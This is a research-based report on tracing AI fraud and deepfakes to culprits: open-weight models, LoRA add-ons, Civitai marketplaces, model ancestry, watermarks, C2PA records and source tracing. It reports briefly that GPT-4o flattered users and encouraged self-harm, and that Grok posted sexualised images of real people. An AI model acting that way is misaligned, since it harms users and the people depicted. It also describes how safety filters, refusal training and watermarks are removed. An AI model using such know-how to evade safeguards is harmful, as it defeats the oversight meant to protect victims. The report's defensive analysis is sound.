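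News coverage exaggerates this pattern, because an arrest over a small scam may appear only in a local paper. Wealthy individuals can also recover their money. In 2025, scammers imitating the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million to free hostages who did not exist. Prosecutors recovered almost all of it.

Fraudsters who take smaller sums from each victim are more likely to be caught when investigators can connect the cases. In April 2026, police in Dubai and Thailand, working with the FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security, arrested at least 276 people and dismantled at least nine centres that ran cryptocurrency investment scams. According to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026), FBI agents found victims across the United States through complaints to the bureau's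 Internet Crime Complaint Center, interviewed victims, and analysed bank and cryptocurrency records. Meta also supplied what officials called "critical information".

The announcement does not mention AI, and the scams it describes can work without AI. The scammers befriended or courted people online, then steered them to fake investment sites. But investigators could use the same approach against a gang that uses voice clones, as long as victims report the fraud and someone notices that they paid into the same accounts. A complaint that produces no result at first may still help investigators build a larger case later.

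### Does AI make fraud harder to solve?

Police rarely solved fraud even before voice cloning was cheap. The Police Foundation, a British think tank, reported in 2018 that only 3% of frauds recorded by police in England and Wales led to a charge, a caution or a similar outcome, compared with 13.5% of crimes in general. In the same year, the American think tank Third Way estimated that fewer than 1% of malicious cyber incidents in the United States led to any enforcement action. Third Way's estimate also includes hacking, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

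Both figures also depend on what counts as a case. Many victims never report the fraud, and counting those frauds would lower the rates further. But a single arrest can stop someone who has cheated hundreds of people, even if prosecutors charge only a few of those frauds.

These rates are already so low that AI cannot make an ordinary victim's prospects much worse. If AI halved the British rate, the share of recorded frauds without such an outcome would rise from 97% to 98.5%. The Perkins probably would not have got their money back from a scammer who could imitate their son without AI, either. AI is therefore not necessarily the reason a voice-clone scam goes unsolved.

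No police force appears to publish a separate solve rate for AI-enabled fraud, so nobody can directly measure how AI affects the rate. AI could lower it without making any single scam harder to trace. If AI lets scammers commit twice as many frauds and police still solve the same number, the share solved will halve. AI could also raise the amount at stake in each case. Italian companies lost large sums to impersonators before Fideuram did, including €18 million at the engineering group Maire Tecnimont, but il Giornale argues that a cloned voice makes the deception harder to spot, even for people who handle huge sums every day.

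Voice cloning also removes much of the evidence that a caller's voice provides. In an ordinary phone scam, an expert can compare a recording with a suspect's voice, and a victim may remember an accent. A hosted voice service may make up for some of this loss by creating new evidence, a record of the scammer's account, like the one Carpenter used. If the scammer runs a downloaded model instead, investigators get no such record.

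## What is lost when anyone can download the model

Suppose a man wants to make a fake nude picture of a colleague from a holiday photo he found online. To use a hosted model he needs an account, which usually means giving an email address and sometimes a payment card. The provider's filters may refuse his request, but either way the provider can log the request, the photo he submits, the time and his IP address. Developers of hosted models can also update their filters, revoke access or shut the system down, as Zhang notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). If the colleague complains, the provider can search for the account, and a court can order it to hand over its records.

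If he downloads an open-weight model instead, the request never leaves his computer. The developer has no log to search and no account to suspend. The site that supplied the model may have logged the download, but for a popular model that log could have millions of entries. Image files sometimes contain details of the model and software used to make them, but offenders can often strip these out, according to *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them. Police who seize the man's computer may find the model and his requests on it, but by then they already have a suspect.

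*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that developers who release weights cannot monitor how people use them or attribute misuse to a source. The concession is notable because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself. The framework covers only the most capable general-purpose models, and many deepfake tools are smaller and older, but the same limits apply to any model that runs on a user's own machine.

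Many people who make such pictures use a "nudify" app, which turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude within minutes and needs no technical skill. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes these apps as easy-to-use interfaces to a model's abilities. Even if an app's operator downloaded the model, the operator can keep the same records as any other hosted service if customers send their photos to the operator's servers.

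| | Hosted model | Nudify app running an open-weight model on its own servers | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the request | The provider | The app's operator | Only the user |
| Records held by others | Account, request log, perhaps a payment | The same, if the operator keeps them | At most, a log of the download |
| Who can cut the user off | The provider | The operator | Nobody |
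| Who can answer a court order | The provider | The operator, if anyone can find them | The hosting site, about the download only |

### Why a release cannot be recalled

In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. People were downloading it from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have changed or deleted the copies people already had.

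Users can remove the safeguards that come with a downloaded model. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a filter meant to block explicit pictures. Anyone running the model could turn the filter off by changing one setting in the code, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues explain in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Developers can also train a model to refuse requests or to lose a dangerous ability, but further training can undo this. According to Casper and colleagues, even the most resistant methods last only several hundred steps of such training when outside testers attack them. Lasting thousands of steps might not help much either, because an attacker could run that many in minutes for tens of dollars.

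Filtering the training data seems to make more difference. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai, a site where users share image and video models, and found 37,075 modified models with explicit tags based on the first generation of Stable Diffusion but only 186 based on the second. The researchers caution that changes in the model's design and in users' tastes may also have contributed to the gap. People who wanted explicit pictures could keep using the first generation, so the safer version did not replace it.

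Some developers now release models in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them for everyone. Once the weights are public, though, the developer has no more control over them than if it had published them on the first day.

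### From a company's model to an unknown person's picture

Harmful pictures often come from a modified version of the model that the original developer released. A fake nude of an actress might start with a base model such as Stable Diffusion, which was released by an identifiable company. Someone then trains a copy further on explicit pictures (fine-tuning) and uploads the result. Another person makes a small add-on that lets the model reproduce the actress's face. Someone else may package all this as an app that customers can use at the press of a button.

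The add-on is usually a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are mostly large grids of numbers, called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

A 3,000 × 3,000 matrix *W* contains nine million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the add-on contains only 2 × 3,000 × 16 = 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports guidance saying that making a LoRA of a particular person could take as few as 20 pictures, 15 minutes and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some high-end home computers have. The file is small enough to share easily, and it works offline with a copy of the matching base model.

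Many of the people who make and share these add-ons are known only by a username. Civitai also let users pay strangers to make them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 of these paid requests, called bounties, made between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% asked for a LoRA. The paper identifies 323 requests for deepfakes of real people, of whom 289 were women and 31 were men. In four cases the requester said the person was themselves or their spouse, a claim nobody could easily check.

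Payments averaged only about six dollars, and comments suggest that some requesters also paid people outside Civitai's system, which would leave the site with no record of those payments. One person chooses the victim, another builds the tool, and anyone who later gets the tool can make pictures with it without dealing with either of them.

When anyone can download the model, it is harder to say who the deployer is. If one person downloads an add-on, makes a picture and posts it, that person is the deployer, even if nobody knows their name. With a nudify app, the operator chose the model and sells the pictures, but the customer chose the victim, so either could be called the deployer. Someone who commissions an add-on of a particular actress and shares it is arguably a deployer too. If all these people use pseudonyms, often the only party investigators can name is the company that released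 the base model, which is the furthest from the harm and may not be liable for it.

The law is also unclear about who is responsible. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 US state laws on intimate deepfakes and point out that several make it a crime to create such images without clearly defining who in the chain counts as the creator. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modified models as an open question. Rules that bind only the original developer can also lose their effect once others modify the model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, observe that those who modify other people's models range from individuals to large corporations across the world.

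### Working out a model's ancestry

An investigator who has a model file can sometimes tell which model it descends from. Training from scratch normally starts with random numbers, so two models with separate origins have largely unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a modified copy still resembles its parent. Casper and colleagues review statistical tests of whether two models have separate origins, and methods that reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone.

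Comparing two models takes little compute, but tracing the ancestry of every model on a site takes far more, because *n* models form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. For 5,000 models, that is about 12.5 million comparisons, and Hugging Face has more than a million models. People also often average the weights of several models, which makes ancestry harder to trace because most existing methods are designed to find a single parent. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, so the new model picks up some of the old one's behaviour without inheriting its weights. A recent method that needs only a model's outputs might help with such cases.

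None of these methods is reliable against someone who deliberately hides a model's origins, but Tse and colleagues think the methods can still make anonymous misuse harder, as can watermarks in the weights. Developers seem slow to adopt them. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of 16 popular open-weight models or model families, including several often used for deepfakes, and found no mention of either technique, though developers may use them without saying so.

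The bigger problem for victims is that they usually have a picture but not the model file that ancestry inference requires. The method can help a hosting site trace an upload, or police who have already seized a computer. Even when the inference is correct, it only identifies an earlier model, which thousands or millions of other people may also have downloaded.

### How much misuse involves open weights?

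Nobody appears to have measured what share of harmful deepfakes people make with downloaded models, so the best evidence comes from counts of the tools. Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected data on every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 such models, with 14.9 million downloads, or about 430 each. LoRAs made up 80% of the models.

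The researchers then examined the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face. All were based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, a newer open-weight family from Black Forest Labs. The researchers judged about 2,080 to be deepfake models, 96% of which targeted women. Not all of the targets were famous. One person with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

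This is strong evidence that people build deepfake tools from open weights, but it does not show how many pictures they made or how many victims there were. One download may lead to thousands of images or to none. Many of the models may have had no sexual purpose, since uploaders tagged only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models as "sexy" and 0.2% as "nude". Those tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual images, because Civitai at the time banned sexual pictures of real people but not models of them, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit labels.

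Some Civitai users trained models on the site rather than offline. According to Kamachee and colleagues, Civitai reported that people used it to train 446,000 LoRAs in 2024, so it may hold account records for some of the people who made deepfake tools.

Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular open-weight video model families by counting search results on Reddit and Civitai. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the results in three explicit Reddit forums, compared with 16% in three ordinary ones. But on Civitai it accounted for 94% of explicit videos and 91% of the rest, which suggests that it is popular there overall. The researchers used explicit content of all kinds, including content that shows no real person, as a rough guide to non-consensual use.

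They also made a smaller comparison with Grok Imagine, a hosted video model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In November 2025, it accounted for 12.7% of the explicit results in their Reddit sample. In late December, people began using Grok's image editor to make sexualised pictures of real people, at a rate of up to 7,751 an hour. Ding and colleagues add that Grok posted thousands of such images of women and girls in replies on X. Hosted models can also cause harm on a very large scale, but xAI could change the model for everyone and should have been able to see which accounts had made the requests.

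The most direct evidence that offenders value being untraceable is the advice they give each other. The IWF reports that on some dark-web forums, people who make AI child sexual abuse images warn each other not to use hosted services such as Grok Imagine, because the provider might identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use them. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on one forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known abuse victims. The IWF calls open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, the "tool of choice" for these offenders.

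That judgement is based on what analysts have seen, and the IWF gives no breakdown by model. People on dark-web forums are also likely to be more careful than most. On the open web, analysts found AI companion sites that generated criminal images during sexual chats. Members of the public had reached some of these sites through adverts on mainstream social media. Whatever model such a site runs, its users send their requests to a service that someone else operates.

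*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, a 14% rise. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that new open-source video models may have contributed to the increase in videos. The IWF's totals cannot confirm this, because the charity does not record whether they did and the totals depend partly on where its analysts look.

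Counts of visitors to nudify apps are even weaker evidence about open weights. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the research company Graphika that counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 providers of synthetic intimate images in September 2023. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the growth of nudify apps largely to modified open-weight models, which is plausible. But a visitor count does not show which model an app runs, and an operator could be passing customers' photos to a hosted model instead.

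### The case for openness

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that users of hosted services are often untraceable too. If the provider does not check identities, a user with a throwaway email address and a borrowed payment card may leave a complete log that does not identify them. Hosting is more dependable for stopping misuse than for tracing it, because a provider can suspend an account or block a type of request without learning the user's name.

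An offender can also be easy to identify even when the software is not. The IWF says 11 boys were identified as having made or shared the sexual deepfakes in a 2023 Spanish case with 20 victims, apparently the one in Almendralejo. In South Korea, teenagers made up more than 80% of those arrested over a 2024 wave of such images. Schoolchildren tend to target people they know and share the results with people who know them, so witnesses may matter far more than an AI company's records.

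Openness also has benefits, which Tse and colleagues group as outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often need the weights, and companies can use them to build products without paying to train a model from scratch. An organisation with sensitive data can run the model on its own premises, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt it to their language. Open models also give customers an alternative to a handful of large providers.

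These are good reasons to publish a general-purpose model, but hardly any of them apply to an add-on whose only function is to reproduce a woman's face without her consent. Hosting sites can therefore remove such add-ons with little harm to research or competition. They can also record who uploads them. Hawkins and colleagues traced the 34,439 "Celebrity" models to only 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975. Banning a few prolific users could therefore remove many files. Civitai had also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to generate child sexual abuse images, and the researchers found no models there for generating photorealistic pictures of minors.

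Enforcement has been less consistent for adults. Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, it banned all models designed to reproduce real people. Kamachee and colleagues recount that users responded by archiving more than 5,000 of these models and reuploading them to Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite breaking the site's rules and drawing repeated removal requests.

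According to Tse and colleagues, the main controls left after a model is released are identity checks and monitoring by hosting sites and by businesses that run the models. If a site checked uploaders' identities, a victim could at least find out who had published a model of her face. Identifying the person who used it would be much harder, because the site would have to check everyone who downloaded the file and would still have no record of copies they passed on privately.

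## What watermarks and signed records can and cannot prove

If no company or website has a record of who made a fake, the file itself might still contain some evidence. Companies add such evidence in two main ways. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that states how, when and with what tool someone made or edited it. A watermark is a hidden signal in the picture, sound or text that a detector can test for. Both can help people recognise AI content, but they are much less useful for finding the person who made it.

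### How a signed record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations. It calls the records Content Credentials. Suppose an AI image generator produces a picture of a flooded street. Creating and checking its record takes five steps:

1. The generator's software computes a hash of the picture, which is a short code calculated from the file's data. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash.
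2. The software writes a statement of origin, for example that an AI system made the picture on a certain date, and includes the hash.
3. The company signs the statement with a private key, a secret number that only the company should have.
4. The software attaches a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to that company.
5. A viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the statement. It then checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

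The two hashes will differ if someone later repaints part of the street, and the signature check will fail if someone rewrites the statement. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), C2PA also certifies generators, checking tools and certificate authorities that follow its specification. Cameras can sign photographs in much the same way, and Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do so in October 2023.

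The checks cover less than a viewer might assume. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, C2PA's only security claims are that checking software can detect tampering with the credentials and can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range" of data that the hash leaves out. The critique argues that a sound system would detect a change to any part of the file, including its other metadata.

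Even a perfect check would not show that a picture is truthful. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a signature can show the statement hasn't changed since it was signed, but can't reveal events that nobody recorded or establish that the scene was real. A signed photograph of a staged car crash would pass all five steps.

The more serious weakness for tracing a culprit is that the record is easy to lose. Adding one is optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Someone can therefore hide a picture's origin without breaking the cryptography. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a platform could deter removal only by treating a missing record as suspicious, and that this would require people to attach records to all content, both genuine and synthetic.

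### How a detector tests for a watermark

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot that removes an attached signed record. It holds much less information than the signed record, but it can contain a reference number that leads to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

In one common watermark design for pictures, the generator hides a company's string of 48 bits (ones and zeros) through changes too small for people to notice. A detector reads 48 bits back from a suspect picture and counts how many match. Compression and cropping can flip some bits, so the company accepts an imperfect match, say 41 bits or more.

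The detector will also read 48 bits from a picture with no watermark. Each of those has an even chance of matching, like a coin toss. The probability that at least 41 match is the number of ways to get 41 to 48 matches, divided by the number of possible strings:

[C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 88 million / 281 trillion ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

About 3 in 10 million unmarked pictures pass the watermark test by chance. A company can safely rely on a test with this false-positive rate to check whether its own model made a particular picture, but a platform that tested 100 million unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 31.

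Suppose the company gives each of its million accounts a different 48-bit string, so that a watermark identifies the account. An investigator who compares one picture with every string is running a million tests. If the picture came from a camera or another company's model, the investigator can expect 1,000,000 × 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about 0.3, false matches, and has a 27% chance of matching the picture to at least one innocent customer.

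The company can reduce this risk by requiring more matching bits, but it will then miss more real watermarks. The last column below assumes that compression had a 10% chance of flipping each bit of a real watermark.

| Matching bits required | False-positive rate per comparison | Expected false matches among a million accounts | Damaged watermarks still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 of 48 | 3 in 10 million | 0.3 | 90% |
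| 44 of 48 | 8 in 10 billion | 0.0008 | 47% |

A longer string would also help, but hiding more bits tends to make a watermark more noticeable or more fragile. The calculation assumes that the bits from unmarked pictures behave like independent coin tosses. That may not be true of a real detector, so a company should measure its false-positive rate on many genuine pictures before accusing anyone.

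Text watermarks influence which tokens (words or parts of words) a language model chooses. In a typical scheme, the developer secretly puts a quarter of all tokens on a "green list" and makes the model choose them slightly more often. An unmarked passage of 300 tokens would contain about 75 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 7.5. If the marked model chooses green tokens 35% of the time, its 300-token passages will average 105, which is four standard deviations higher.

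Short passages are harder to identify. In 100 tokens, the same model would average 35 green tokens instead of 25, a difference of only 2.3 standard deviations. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector would catch about 94% of the long watermarked passages but only half of the short ones.

Researchers often compare text and voice watermarks at that 1% false-positive rate, which is about 32,000 times the rate in the 48-bit example. A method that performs well at 1% may be useful for spotting AI text in bulk, but searching a million accounts at that rate would produce about 10,000 false matches.

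### Watermarks in models that anyone can download

The provider of a hosted model can add a watermark before the user receives the output. Someone who runs an open-weight model can skip that step, and Casper and colleagues call such external tools trivial for users to disable. Researchers have therefore tried to train the watermark into the model's weights, so that the model produces marked output however people run it. Tse and colleagues warn that users can remove these watermarks too, by training the model further or editing its weights.

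Most of the recent tests concern text. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and send each token through only a few of them. Its method, Watermarking of Experts (WoE), trains three secretly chosen experts to favour certain tokens, called green tokens. To test a text, developers run it through a copy of the marked model to see where those experts were active. They then count the green tokens that follow and compare the count with what the unmarked model would predict.

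Across eight models, WoE detected an average of 92.5% of marked 300-token texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 100 tokens it detected about half. The researchers then trained two of the marked models further on ordinary web text. After 1,000 steps, WoE still detected 60.4% of the texts from one model and 65.5% from the other, while two older methods detected between 17% and 39%.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) watermarks a model's text by changing only the model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a score for each possible token. The detector measures how much more likely a text is under the marked model than under the original. Detection was nearly perfect when the marked model had not been modified further. The researchers then trained a marked model to follow instructions, as many people do with downloaded models for legitimate reasons. The detector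 still identified all of that model's news-style text, but only about 70% of its answers to instructions.

*OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method called OpenMark, which trains the model and the detector together. It detected 92% of texts from unmodified models. After 1,500 steps of training on mathematics problems, that fell to 17%, compared with 8% for the best older method. Before this extra training, the watermark also distinguished well between models. The detectors for three marked models each identified 91% to 92% of their own model's text and falsely flagged at most 1.3% of another's.

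| Method | Unmodified model | After further training | Older methods in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoE | 92% and 95% on the two models | 60% and 66% after 1,000 steps | 17% to 39% |
| OpenStamp | Over 99% | 100% on news text, 70% on answers to instructions | 78% to 97% on news text, 9% to 71% on answers |
| OpenMark | 92% | 43% after 300 steps, 17% after 1,500 | At most 22%, then 8% |

All these figures are at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the three methods can't be ranked fairly because the models and training differed. The figures show that built-in watermarks are becoming harder to remove and that none is permanent. Rewriting the text also weakens them. When te Lintelo and colleagues had another model paraphrase the marked texts, detection fell to 35% for one model and 57% for the other. Detection was higher for OpenStamp, at 91% and 79% on its two main test models, partly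 because it is designed to favour the same tokens in passages with similar meanings.

WoE and OpenStamp also require the developer to keep the original, unmarked weights private, so these methods cannot protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. Much of the deepfake software on sites such as Civitai is based on such models.

There is less evidence about watermarks in pictures. Xue and colleagues trained a watermark into an image model and detected 90% of its pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%, with a 4.6% loss on a standard measure of quality. That result is for an unmodified model, so it does not show whether the watermark would survive if someone added a LoRA like those shared on Civitai.

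### Voice watermarks on a phone line

The Perkins heard their supposed son over the phone, where a watermark is unlikely to survive. Phone companies and calling apps compress speech with software called a codec, which saves capacity by discarding sound that listeners probably won't miss. A good watermark is also sound that listeners don't notice, so codecs tend to damage it.

Newer codecs that use AI are a particular problem for audio watermarks because they rebuild speech from a compact description instead of passing on the original sound. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) report in *CRAW* that watermarks added after a voice is generated fail when the audio passes through these neural codecs or noise-removal software. Both are routine in storing and sending audio, so a watermark can disappear even if nobody tries to remove it. Their own method is more robust. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech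 Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) trained a watermarking system on audio from certain neural codecs, with promising results, and the watermarks also resisted codecs not used in training.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) tests a system meant to protect smartphone users from voice scams. On clean audio, the system detected 93% of marked samples, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers also tested it with four codecs used for internet calls (G.711, G.722, Opus and Speex). The watermark still worked with codecs that preserve more of the sound, but heavy compression weakened it substantially.

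Even at the error rates for clean audio, a phone that checked calls for watermarks would give many false alarms in everyday use. Suppose that one call in 1,000 contains a marked synthetic voice, and that the same rates apply to whole calls. In 1,000 calls, the phone would probably catch the marked one but also give about ten false warnings, and most people would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

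Speed also matters, because a warning after the call is little use to a parent who has already paid. According to *CallShield* (2026), AudioSeal, a well-known speech watermark, works on one-second clips with 16,000 samples per second and cannot process them live. Traditional phone lines carry only 8,000 samples per second.

Software adds most voice watermarks after the model has finished, so a user can skip that step, as with watermarks for pictures. In *NeuMark-Native*, Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) instead add the signal while the system is generating the speech, which makes the watermark harder to leave out of a finished product. They report robust detection after 11 kinds of signal processing and nine neural codecs. However, their method does not alter the underlying speech model, so someone who has that model could presumably run it without the watermarking parts.

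### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

Most people will never run a detector, so they depend on social media platforms to read the marks and display a label. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, first tested this in October 2025 with 516 posts on five major platforms, and all five repeatedly failed to label AI content. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (2026) reports a second test, which used more than 200 pictures and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Most platforms had improved since October, but the best two, LinkedIn and Pinterest, labelled only 67%.

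Some of these failures came from poor coordination. Meta helps to lead C2PA, yet Indicator found that Meta's AI tool did not appear to add Content Credentials. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the standards body IPTC, explains that the tool instead recorded the AI origin in one of IPTC's own metadata fields, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not checking. Instagram, which Meta owns, did recognise some of the pictures.

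In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran a similar test with ten AI tools (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). By then, EU law required providers of new generative AI systems to mark their output. The researchers generated 17 realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, and 15 contained machine-readable signs of their AI origin. They uploaded the files unchanged, and a day later the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

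| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Instagram's apparent large improvement may be partly real, but the two tests used different tools and the second was small. Some labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. The two files from Google's Gemini carried several kinds of mark, and every platform labelled them, which shows that labelling can work.

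Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the signals, but not the ones that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read. Google's tool looks for SynthID, a watermark in the content itself. This is good evidence, though from only a few files, that an image or video watermark can survive an upload that strips the attached record.

These tests were easy because nobody was trying to hide anything. The same researchers examined 500 real posts from the four platforms. They counted 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and politics. They used the EU's wider definition of a deepfake, which includes realistic places and events as well as people. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample whose view counts were known had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers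 counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes, and the true labelling rate could be lower or higher.

A victim who finds an unlabelled picture could try the AI companies' own detectors. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (2026) found that seven of the providers it examined did not appear to have a public one. Among the rest, only one company's detector recognised all the test images from its own generator. A victim who doesn't know which tool made the picture would have to try every detector, and negative results would prove very little.

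### From a mark to a person

All these systems need cooperation from whoever makes or runs the AI tool. A fraudster can choose a tool that adds no marks, such as an old open-weight model. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) suggests that AI services could keep records linking each piece of content to an account, which would help even if a file lost its mark. But such records also require the service's cooperation, and they raise privacy concerns.

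A missing mark does not prove that a clip is genuine, though it can make that slightly more likely. Suppose that half of the suspicious clips sent to a newspaper are fake, and that 30% of the fakes still have a detectable mark when they arrive. If a clip has no mark, the probability that it is fake falls from 50% to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or 41%, so an editor who treated unmarked clips as genuine would often be wrong.

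Finding a mark is much stronger evidence than finding none, but it usually identifies only the tool. If police had found a watermark in a recording of the Perkin call, they might have learned which company's software made the voice, but not who was calling. An AI mark also doesn't always mean the whole picture is invented, because someone may have used an AI tool to edit a genuine photograph. The attached record and the watermark can contradict each other, and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats such a contradiction as a useful reason to investigate further.

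Supporters of watermarks can reply that many people are careless. A student who makes a fake with a popular app may not know that the fake contains a hidden mark, and someone in a hurry may not bother to remove it. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 31 AI-generated or 3D-rendered posts with a visible sign of their origin in the picture or video, and on 14 of these the sign was just a small Gemini logo in the corner. People who leave a visible logo in place will probably leave an invisible watermark too.

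That is a good reason to use watermarks, since they burden users very little. But it's weak evidence that watermarks catch fraudsters, because 25 of the 31 posts also had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption, so most of those people were apparently not hiding their use of AI. Watermarks are likely to work best against impulsive offenders who use mainstream hosted tools, and who also tend to leave accounts and witnesses behind. Gangs that defraud banks have much more reason to choose their tools carefully.

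Signing genuine content does not require a fraudster's cooperation. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* (2026) describes a British government trial that adds signed records to some of its own content, so a person who doubts an official video could check whether it came from the government. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese article on AI disinformation in Ukraine, reports that broadcasters increasingly need the C2PA standard to prove that their own footage is real, as fakes become indistinguishable from real footage. Many had originally hoped the standard would expose fakes.

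The same idea can work for phone calls. CallShield hides authentication messages in successive 40-millisecond pieces of a genuine caller's speech, and the receiving phone reads them during the call. A bank could use a system like this when it calls its customers. It would help a family less unless both phones supported it, and a scammer could still claim to be calling from a borrowed phone.

Signing also prevents fraud only if people refuse to act on unsigned requests. Fideuram's chairman received his first message from a number he did not recognise, and the fraud went ahead anyway. A missing signature might not have stopped it either, unless the bank's payment system had required a signature before releasing money. Companies can impose such a rule on staff far more easily than social platforms can on the public, because most genuine photographs and videos still have no signed record.

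Signed records can also expose honest people. The technology writer Mike Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary maker films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. Her distributors require editing software that supports C2PA, and hers asked for her name, email address and country during installation. If the software puts those details in the record, the footage could identify her even though she used no AI. A fraudster installing the same software could give a false name.

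## Tracing a fake to a model, an account or an agent's owner

Software that generates speech or pictures leaves accidental traces in its output, with or without a watermark. People are poor at noticing them. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that sounded artificial, and they did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech. A trained classifier can do far better and can sometimes tell which generator made a clip, a task researchers call source tracing. Its main advantage over watermarks and signed records is that it doesn't depend on the fraudster's cooperation.

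### Recognising a generator by its traces

Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro (2026), in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, describe one such system for speech. It turns four seconds of a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. A neural network then compares patches of that picture with stored examples from the generators in its training data. If *d* is the squared distance between a patch and an example, the similarity score is:

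log[(*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny constant, so a closer match gets a higher score. The system picks the generator whose examples match best.

The system also needs a way to reject clips from generators outside its training data. Negroni and colleagues use the gap between the best-matching generator and the second best. A clip from an unknown generator tends to resemble several known ones weakly, so the system labels the source unknown when the gap is small.

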